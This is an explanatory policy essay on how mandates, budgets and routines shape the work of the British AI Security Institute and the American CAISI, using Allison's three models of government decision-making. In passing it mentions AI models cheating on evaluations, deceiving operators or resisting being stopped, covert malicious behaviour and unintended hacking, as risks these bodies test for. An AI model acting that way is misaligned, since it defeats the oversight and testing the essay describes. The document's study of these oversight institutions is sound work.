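# How mandates and routines shape what government AI safety bodies produce

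## What government AI safety bodies are and where they sit

A government AI safety body is a state unit whose main job is to evaluate advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. Most are small, and their staff are largely researchers and engineers. They test private companies' models, but most have no power to compel those companies to do anything.

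Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a group to study foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, and by September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where several leading developers agreed to let governments test their newest models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute, and in the same week the US vice president, Kamala Harris, announced an American counterpart. The Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

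*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons why governments needed their own laboratories to test models that companies were already testing. Developers had no common standard for the quality of their tests, and some tests touch on national security, so only government staff with access to sensitive information may run them. Britain's institute stated a broader aim, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union announced a network for such bodies to share what they learned.

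### What they test and what they produce

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities, or the safeguards its developer has put on it, before the public can use the model.

Suppose the evaluators want to know whether a new model can break into a computer network without human help. They build a practice network, seal it off from the internet, and hide a short string of text on one of its machines. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the string. The evaluators run the exercise many times, and the model's score is the share of runs in which it finds the string. They can compare that score with an earlier model's, or with the results of skilled people on the same network.

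The score is less reliable than it looks. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank), a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators therefore have to try several set-ups to find the model's best performance. They then have to read its working, which can run to hundreds of pages, to check whether it reached the answer by brute force or failed only because the exercise was faulty. Cheating is also enough of a concern that the American centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post on it.

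An evaluation also depends on how much access the developer gives the evaluators. Black-box access lets them send the model questions and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests during final tuning, so it also matters whether evaluators get the version from before that step or only the tuned one. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can negotiate all of this access or refuse it.

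In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, studies the damage, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. An AI safety body can run similar tests on AI models, but it usually needs the developer's consent to access them and cannot impose any requirements afterwards.

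An output is anything that a government AI safety body produces, such as evaluations, reports, guidelines, standards, advice and agreements. The American centre's work in 2026 gives an idea of the range. It assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before release, assessments after it and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre also agreed with GSA, the agency that does much of the federal government's buying, to write guidelines and checklists for officials choosing AI tools. Its director held technical meetings with administration officials and the developer Anthropic about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

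Advice of that last kind often leaves no public trace. Other findings are published only in another organisation's documents. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is decent evidence that the British institute's work reached the developers in a form they chose to credit, but weaker evidence that it did more testing than the American centre, since developers decide what goes into their own documents.

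### What the first bodies had in common

The standard description of the early institutes comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It groups the British, American and Japanese bodies together because all three were technical institutions inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI in their country and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, and they also did related research, helped to develop standards, and acted as go-betweens for governments, companies and outside researchers.

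This account is accurate as history but needs correcting for late 2026, mostly on the matter of safety. The British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from the names of their bodies. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when, as IFP notes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign developments. By October 2026, "super intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the American body's name because President Trump prefers the term. Its tasks still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but NIST now also expects it to follow the international competition in AI and to resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

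The American centre has kept its technical character. Transformer reports a wide belief that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Companies and other agencies still have no legal duty to act on its findings. A bill that the House science committee passed in June 2026 would establish the centre in statute and, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, bar it from having any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The European Union's AI Office is the large exception among government AI safety bodies, because it can demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

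IAPS also recorded early criticisms of the model. Some critics thought the institutes were too narrow and paid too little attention to competitiveness, or to fairness and bias. Some thought they were too close to industry. Others expected them to duplicate the work of existing bodies, especially standards organisations. The American centre has since taken on competitiveness, so that part of the first criticism no longer applies there. The concern about duplication has held up fairly well, given how many other agencies the centre must now coordinate with to do its tests.

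### Staff and money

ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the congressional negotiators' statement on the spending law, which provides at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, with "up to $10,000,000" of that going through the centre. The other $5 million is borrowed from a federal fund for upgrading government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) records that in July 2024 the fund put $10 million into the centre, then still the US AI Safety Institute, to build evaluation tools and test models. IFP spreads that sum over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which gives $5 million a year.

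Both figures are therefore right, because they count different things. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, and the loan brought the total to about $15 million. On IFP's schedule, the loan ran out with the fiscal year on 30 September, so the lower figure may have been the total by the time of the Associated Press story in November. The centre could also have received less than the $10 million maximum.

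The sources also disagree on how the American budget compares with Britain's. ABC News puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding. The British budgets these ratios imply are similar, at about $80 million (eight times $10 million) and just under $90 million (six times $15 million).

| | UK institute | US centre |
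|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); CAISI (June 2025); CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| Host department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's, according to Transformer | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
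| Money per year | Roughly $80–90 million, as the ratios in ABC News and Transformer imply | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026, plus about $5 million from the loan |

The centre's $10 million is only about half of one per cent of NIST's total 2026 budget of $1,847.1 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for a little over forty people and no computing. It also estimates that a bare-bones centre needs $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 needs $84 million. IFP wants the centre to grow, so its estimates call for some caution. The higher figure is close to the British institute's budget, but this is not independent confirmation because IFP used that institute's staffing as one of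 its yardsticks.

The gap between American and British funding may well widen. For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million and told NIST to use the same sum to run a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, which would leave less for testing models. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so the annual figure is not yet known, but even over several years it would far exceed the American increase.

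A body with a few dozen staff may leave a test undone or a report unwritten because nobody had time. Anyone who suspects a political reason should rule out this explanation first.

### The departments around them

An AI safety body depends on its host department, which pays its staff and can give it orders. It also works alongside agencies that have their own uses for AI. Commerce departments want AI to bring growth, investment and exports; the US Department of Commerce says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities." Defence departments want systems that give their forces an advantage and keep working under enemy attack. Intelligence agencies want to know what foreign systems can do and to use AI to collect and analyse intelligence, and they generally prefer to keep what they learn secret.

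These aims are all compatible with safety testing. A defence ministry, for example, has good reason to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But the aims lead to different decisions about the same test result. A serious flaw in a new American model is a reason for delay to a safety official, a threat to sales to a trade official, and may be a useful secret to an intelligence officer. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for Defense), partly because Commerce's growth mission could conflict with safety.

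The British institute also has close ties to the security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

The US centre's place in government was still changing in the autumn of 2026. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with a senior War Department official among its other leaders. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that its stated task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in the technology. Days later CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to move three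 of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The centre formally remains part of NIST, but by November two former officials were telling the Associated Press that it also had an informal reporting line to the White House. Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

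The British and American bodies began in the same week with nearly the same features, but three years later they look rather different. The British body is growing, and its findings appear in AI developers' own safety documents. The American body has no permanent head and, according to ABC News, has stopped publishing its research. Much of the difference might come from funding, a change of president, the instructions each body works under, the routines of its host organization, or the influence of more powerful agencies around it. Why do these bodies produce what they do, and does their work serve the safety goals they declared?

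## Three explanations of what government bodies do

Political scientists were debating such questions long before any government tested an AI model, and much of the debate concerns the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy spent a week in secret talks with a group of advisers known as ExCom (short for Executive Committee), then announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union later removed the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1969) explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

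He introduces the three ideas with a game of chess. An observer who sees the moves but not who makes them will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that the pieces belong to separate organisations, each moving its own set by a fixed plan. Or the moves might look like the result of an argument between several players who share the pieces but want different things. For example, a rook's move might lose its own side a knight and gain that side nothing, but make the rook the chief guardian of its corner of the board.

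Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Some labels changed between versions, but the three-part scheme stayed.

### Government as a single actor

In the single-actor explanation, a national government has goals and chooses an action to serve them. It lists its options, works out the consequences of each, and picks the option whose consequences it ranks highest. To explain the action, the analyst reasons backwards to a goal that it would have served well.

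Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, specialists at the RAND Corporation, explained the Soviet missiles in this way. If the Soviet Union had only wanted to defend Cuba, fewer missiles, all of them medium-range, would have been enough. It also sent longer-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot. Horelick and Rush concluded that its main goal was to reduce the large American lead in nuclear forces.

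The American response fits the same pattern. ExCom considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Cuba's leader Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Doing nothing would have made American warnings worthless. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have provoked an attack on Berlin. The blockade was forceful, but it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away.

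The main prediction is that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow or its chance of success falls. A government's actions should also be consistent with each other, and they should change when its goals or information change. The weakness is that an imaginative analyst can find a goal to suit almost any action after the event. The explanation can be tested only if the analyst identifies the goal beforehand, for instance from a law or a published strategy.

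### Government as organisations with routines

The routines explanation comes from the study of companies and other large organisations. Herbert Simon argued that people have too little attention and information to compare every possible course of action, so they choose the first one that is good enough. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the business firm on similar ideas in 1963. In their account, a firm first looks for a solution close to the problem and to what it already does, and searches more widely only if that fails. Allison applied all three men's ideas to government.

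This explanation treats what a government body does as the output of an organisation following standing procedures. Leaders can start a procedure, choose between procedures and adjust the details, but they can seldom invent a new one in time to use it. Allison compares this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play that the team has already rehearsed. A rehearsed play works better on average than eleven players each doing what seems best at the moment, but it may suit an unusual situation badly.

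It follows that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it did today. Budgets also change little from one year to the next. Allison expects large changes mainly in three conditions: a sudden abundance of money, a long shortage of it, or a failure too dramatic to deny. He also doubts that formal mandates reveal much about an organisation's working goals. In practice it tries to protect its staff and budget and to avoid certain known disasters, and where its goals conflict it deals with them one at a time, as problems come up. (When following the procedure becomes the purpose, sociologists speak of goal displacement.)

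Allison's best example is the air strike that did not happen. Most of ExCom, including Kennedy, at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The air force started from its existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. It proposed at least 500 sorties to bomb the missile sites, storage depots, airports and, as a favour to the navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The planners did not intend to deceive Kennedy, but they followed American manuals that classed the missiles as mobile. They therefore assumed that some might move before the bombers arrived, and the air force commander would promise no more than 90 per cent success. The missiles in fact took six days to move and reassemble, but Kennedy had chosen the blockade by the time anyone established this.

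### Government as officials bargaining

Allison's main source for the bargaining explanation was Richard Neustadt, whose work on presidential power described how much presidents depend on persuasion. Morton Halperin then developed the approach, partly in a 1972 paper with Allison that combined bargaining with routines, and at more length in his book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). The approach's best-known saying is "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job shapes the position he takes. Allison thought it came from Don K. Price.

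This explanation treats what a government body does as the result of bargaining among officials who share power, disagree about what the government should do, and care about the answer. Sometimes one group wins outright. More often, their competing efforts produce a result that none of them intended.

The bargaining follows regular routes, which Allison calls action-channels. A channel determines who takes part in a decision, at what stage, and with what advantages. An embassy's request for instructions, for example, goes through the State Department, which clears its reply with Defense and the White House. An official's influence within a channel depends on his formal authority, expertise and support from his own organisation, on his skill in using them, and on how strong others think he is. Deadlines and the large number of issues push everyone to take sides quickly, even when the arguments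 are almost evenly balanced, and the more confident people tend to win. This could seriously handicap a scientific body, since an honest evaluator reports how uncertain a test result is and may then lose to an official who sounds confident.

In Allison's account of the missile crisis, the blockade won because of who came to support it. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first saw little reason to risk a confrontation, because he thought the missiles barely altered the nuclear balance. When he realised that Kennedy insisted on a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. By Wednesday evening, the three advisers the president trusted most, his brother, McNamara and his special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, all supported the blockade. The military chiefs and the director of the CIA supported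 the air strike, and Allison thinks this counted against it. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up.

The explanation predicts that results will vary with who takes part and the order in which they speak. It also predicts that officials will mostly defend their own organisations, especially over budgets and equipment. For example, when the American armed services fought over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble and the air force secretary praised it.

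### Objections and replies

Allison's three accounts of the blockade drew heavy criticism, although he described them mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. He also said that his claims about organisations were tendencies which hold "more or less".

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) argued that Allison had neglected the president's power. A president picks the heads of the agencies, decides whose advice to hear, influences budgets and can move tasks from one agency to another. Officials who disagree with him for long enough lose their jobs, so it is misleading to treat him as one bargainer among several. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy overruled ExCom's decision to attack a Cuban anti-aircraft base that had shot down an American plane. He also ruled out the two peaceful options at the start. Krasner considers this the most important decision of the crisis,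 and one that another president might have made differently.

Krasner also disputes some of Allison's evidence. Ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and Allison attributes much of the delay to a quarrel between the CIA and the air force over who should fly it. Krasner counts only five days of quarrelling and attributes the rest to engine failure and bad weather. He also thinks Kennedy had good reasons to prefer the blockade even if the air force had promised a clean strike. Kennedy had learned to distrust military estimates after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, and he could still order a strike if the blockade did not work.

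These corrections seem right, but they only weaken Allison's case, because five days is still a long time to lose to a dispute over jurisdiction in a nuclear crisis.

Krasner also worries that the theory lets leaders escape responsibility. If the bureaucracy produces policy, voters have no reason to punish a leader for it, and leaders gain an excuse. This is a good warning about how people might use the theory, but it does not show that the theory is false.

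Krasner also concedes that when a president pays no attention to an issue, agencies may pursue their own aims and work against each other. He finds Allison more convincing on how officials carry out decisions than on how leaders make them. Kennedy gave the blockade almost all his time and still could not fully control the navy. Allison suspects that the navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move its line of ships closer to Cuba, but he infers this from ships' positions and admits that his account is partly speculative.

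Which explanation fits therefore depends largely on how much attention the president pays. An AI safety body with a few dozen staff would not normally get much of a president's time, and under Krasner's conditions that leaves room for routines and bargaining. The White House took a closer interest in the American centre in the autumn of 2026, so the single-actor explanation deserves more weight from then on. That explanation also suits abrupt changes of direction, such as Nixon's visit to China, which Krasner thinks routines cannot explain. The commerce secretary's decision to refocus the American centre in June 2025 is a smaller example.

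Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) credits Allison with setting out rival explanations explicitly, but concludes that all three need "substantial reformulation". One of its complaints is that his claims follow only loosely from the theories he borrowed. Simon was writing about the limits of individual people, and one way an organisation can get round those limits is to divide a problem among specialists. The paper also objects that simple routines can add up to sophisticated behaviour. For example, a body with a standing rule to build a harder test whenever an AI model passes the old one may keep up with the technology rather well.

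Allison can partly answer this objection, because he says that good routines improve average performance. Krasner also considers them rational when searching for alternatives takes a lot of time or resources. But the objection still matters for AI safety bodies, because evidence that a body follows routines does not show that it has drifted from its goals. A critic would also have to show that the routine gives poor results in cases that matter and that the body keeps to it anyway.

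The saying about where officials sit has fared worst. David Welch argued in 1992 that an official's office is a poor guide to the views he takes, and Hoyt (2000) lists his article among the high-profile critiques of the approach. Krasner had already pointed out that ExCom itself did not fit the saying well. The defence secretary was among the more cautious members, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president. Allison's reply is that people also bring their own convictions and loyalties to a job. This is surely true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any official who disagrees with his department can count as an exception. The saying is easier to defend in the narrower form Allison also gives it, as a prediction about disputes over budgets, procurement and similar matters.

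Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems in the original. The three explanations still provide useful expectations to compare with a particular case, as long as nobody treats them as established laws.

### A model arrives two weeks before launch

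Suppose a country has an AI safety body with forty staff, housed in its commerce ministry. Under its founding text, its first priority is the danger of biological weapons. The body has a well-rehearsed set of hacking tests but no finished test for biology, and it would need a defence laboratory's help to finish one. A company offers it an unreleased model fourteen days before launch. The company's own results suggest the model is slightly better than its predecessor at hacking and much better at biology.

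If the government acts as a single reasoning actor with the goal in the founding text, the body puts most of its effort into biology and borrows experts from the defence laboratory. It reports the problem to the company, which can fix it, and to the ministers who could ask for a delay. It publishes its main findings but leaves out details that would help someone build a weapon. If the government's real goal is to promote exports, the same reasoning leads to a light test, a private conversation with the company and a reassuring summary. Because the prediction depends on the goal, the goal has to be fixed before anyone looks at the result.

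If routines determine what the body does, the hacking tests begin on the first day because they are ready and the staff know how to run them. For biology, the staff adapt a few questions from an older set. They send the results to everyone on the usual distribution list. Some weeks after launch, the body publishes a report in its standard format that compares the new model's hacking scores with the previous model's and mentions biology in a paragraph on limitations.

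If officials bargain, they may spend the first few days deciding who tests what. The defence laboratory claims the biology work and wants to classify the results. The commerce ministry wants the launch to go ahead on time. An intelligence agency wants to know about any security flaw before the company fixes it. They might settle on a narrow, secret biology test by the laboratory and a public hacking test by the safety body. Ministers could then learn more than the company does, and the public might get either nothing or a vague statement that was nobody's first choice.

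One case like this would seldom show which explanation was right. Even a perfectly rational body might run only its hacking tests, because nobody could build a sound biology test in two weeks. Lack of time, staff or access can look just like routine. The evidence is better when it covers several models, or the same body before and after some change. These are the signs to look for:

- When a minister or president openly changes the goals, outputs that soon move in the same direction support the single-actor explanation. Outputs that carry on much as before support routines.
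- Near-identical tests on models with very different dangers suggest routine, as long as the body had the time, staff and access to do something else. If the tests broaden as soon as money arrives, scarcity was probably the reason.
- A test or report that waits while agencies settle who is responsible for it is a sign of bargaining.
- Changes between the evaluators' draft and the published text point to bargaining if they can be traced to other agencies' objections. A report that keeps the same form and timetable whatever the result points to routine.
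- If awkward results stay secret and flattering ones come out, routine is an unlikely cause. Either a leader or a bargain could be responsible, so it matters who gave the order and who objected.
- Officials who change their position when they change jobs support the saying about where people sit. Officials who take the same view from one job to the next count against it.
- A direct order that officials carry out late, or only in part, counts against the single-actor explanation. An order that prevails over the objections of several agencies counts in its favour.

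## What the bodies are told to do

Testing the single-actor explanation requires a goal written down beforehand, and the obvious place to look is a body's mandate, the set of tasks that a law, an executive order or a minister has given it. For example, a mandate could include testing advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, and an outsider could check whether the body had done so.

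A mission statement states a body's purpose without assigning it tasks. The British institute's early aim of minimising surprise from AI would justify almost any AI research, and nobody could show that the institute had neglected that aim until AI caused a surprise.

A government body can be given a job without the legal authority to make others comply. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave the Department of Commerce a mixture of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures", but the reporting requirements fell to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The new institute at NIST therefore had the job of evaluating models but no legal right to see them. It did have some informal leverage. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that being part of government helps such institutes negotiate with reluctant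 companies.

A body's budget determines how much of its mandate it can carry out. The American centre's budget is far too small to cover all its tasks in the AI Action Plan, so someone has to choose which ones to leave undone, without guidance from the mandate.

Ministers can also give informal instructions, in a meeting or a phone call, that officials obey as readily as a written order. The American centre's reported line to the White House could carry such instructions. Outsiders can compare a body's outputs only with its published goals, so they may mistake obedience to an informal instruction for drift from the mandate.

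### The American texts

The American centre's mandate rests mostly on press releases and a web page. The founding announcement tied the institute to Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute carried on because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. For the same reason, the commerce secretary could rewrite its tasks that June without asking Congress.

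The founding announcement of the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 put the institute in charge of the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly evaluating the most advanced models (reprinted by the Florida radio station WKGC as *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). According to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, its tasks included developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content through watermarks (hidden marks that show a machine made it). The institute would also give researchers places to test for risks. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds work on algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy.

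In May 2024 the Department of Commerce published a strategic vision for the institute. The vision rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that "safety fosters innovation". The institute was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support organisations working in the field. Its scope covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

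The next major change came on 3 June, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into CAISI and gave it six tasks.

| Subject | Texts of 2023–24 | Statement of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Risks in scope | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
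| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention |
| Discrimination and privacy | Both in scope | No mention |
| Foreign systems | No separate task | Assess their capabilities, adoption, weaknesses and hidden behaviour, and the state of international competition |
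| Foreign governments | Work with similar institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure American dominance of standards |
| Companies | Partners in research and testing | The centre is industry's main point of contact in government |

The centre kept much of the institute's work. It still evaluates advanced models, works on standards and relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and it remains inside NIST. In October 2024, a national security memorandum from Biden had already made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary testing. The 2025 statement kept that role and widened it to cover collaborative research on "harnessing" AI as well as securing it.

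CAISI's new tasks concern other countries. The 2023 institute was to work with its foreign counterparts, while CAISI must also protect American companies from foreign rules. That is a trade negotiator's job, and it gives a testing body an interest in what other governments conclude from its tests.

In the June 2025 statement, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name, and "trust" and "rights" do not appear. Testing now covers only capabilities that bear on national security and pose a "demonstrable" risk. The 2023 announcement covered models that discriminate against job applicants, but they would be hard to fit under the 2025 statement.

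The mandate is less clear on risks from a model acting on its own. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute had to check whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The 2025 statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. Its list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as", so a director could still test an American model for such behaviour, but no clause requires it.

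The institute never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, but Lutnick presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations" that had limited innovators.

By the following spring, the centre's managers were describing their work in still more commercial terms. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March give the centre five focus areas:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
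- shape the international environment to favour the adoption of American AI;
- track competition between the United States and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

The June 2025 statement mentioned adoption only as something to measure for foreign systems, but promoting it at home came first in the later slides' list of five areas. Testing is not on that list, although another slide includes leading evaluations of frontier American and foreign models among the centre's goals, including cyber, chemical and biological tests. The slides are a manager's summary for an advisory committee, so the order of the items may mean little, but they are still useful evidence of how the people in charge understood their instructions.

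The same slides show how much other work came from the AI Action Plan, which recommends over 90 actions and names NIST in more than 25. Under the plan, NIST is to build and update national security evaluations, and to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It must also measure how much AI raises productivity, and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Some of these jobs belong to other parts of NIST. The plan's actions are formally recommendations, but the slides match NIST's projects to them one by one, which suggests that officials treat them as orders.

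### From AI to "super intelligence"

The next change affected terminology but not the bodies' tasks. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

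In MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump explained the order by saying the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times adds the political motive of improving the image of a technology many Americans have come to dislike.

The order contains no penalties and puts no duties on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). (On 8 October Trump nevertheless wrote that the White House regards people who keep using the old term as "THE ENEMY".)

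The order uses "super intelligence" for everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers usually use the word for an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A program that suggests films therefore counts, and the centre's mandate covers the same technology as before.

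The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days to propose a new legal definition of the term, but only Congress can adopt it. If Congress limited the term to the most capable systems, it might narrow the centre's mandate without changing its list of tasks.

NIST complied quickly. Its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. This fits the single-actor explanation, though an order to replace two words on a website is very easy to carry out.

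The centre's NIST page under the CAISSI name lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, with "SI" replacing "AI". In the two places where the statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the page refers only to "NIST staff". The reason for that edit is unclear. The new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", the reverse of CAISI's name, a change the president's order did not require.

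On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. Its first commitment covers alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and controls to stop models hacking into systems in unintended ways. Neither subject appears in the centre's six tasks. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies' own teams and boards and outside auditors are responsible for the checking. So the administration had accepted these as real risks, but it did not use the renaming to clearly instruct its testing body to work on them.

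### The British texts

British ministers set out three functions for their institute in a November 2023 policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and share information with other governments, companies, researchers and the public.

The paper also named four subjects for evaluation. One was capabilities that people could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or making chemical and biological weapons. The others were harm to society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, meaning an AI system might deceive its operators or resist being stopped. The institute would not be a regulator, and its evaluations would not certify any system as safe.

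On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

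Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said security had been its focus from the start. They were largely right about weapons and cyberattacks, which were priorities in 2023, but less convincing about bias, because the 2023 paper listed biased outputs among the societal harms the institute would study.

Free speech is an odder case, since the 2023 paper had not made it a priority. Kyle may have had an American audience in mind, because he spoke three days after US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI at an AI summit in Paris.

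The announcement's examples left out loss of control, but the institute still planned to study it. Its research agenda, published that May, included autonomous systems and methods for aligning and controlling them. The British mandate was therefore broader than the renaming alone suggested.

Both governments moved away from social harms, but only the American one also told its testers to promote the country's AI industry. Kyle linked the British change to economic growth, but he did not ask the institute to promote British AI or oppose foreign regulation. Summarising the IAPS study in 2024, Iyer expected later institutes, especially those in developing countries, to combine safety with innovation, and one of the original institutes soon did so.

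### Why several goals are a problem

Suppose the American centre finds that a new American model helps untrained people attack power stations. Its evaluation task gives it a reason to publish a warning. But a foreign regulator might use the warning to justify restricting the model, and the centre is supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. A warning might also make the company less willing to hand over its next model. The centre's six tasks have no order of priority, so it could cite its mandate to defend either publishing the warning or withholding it.

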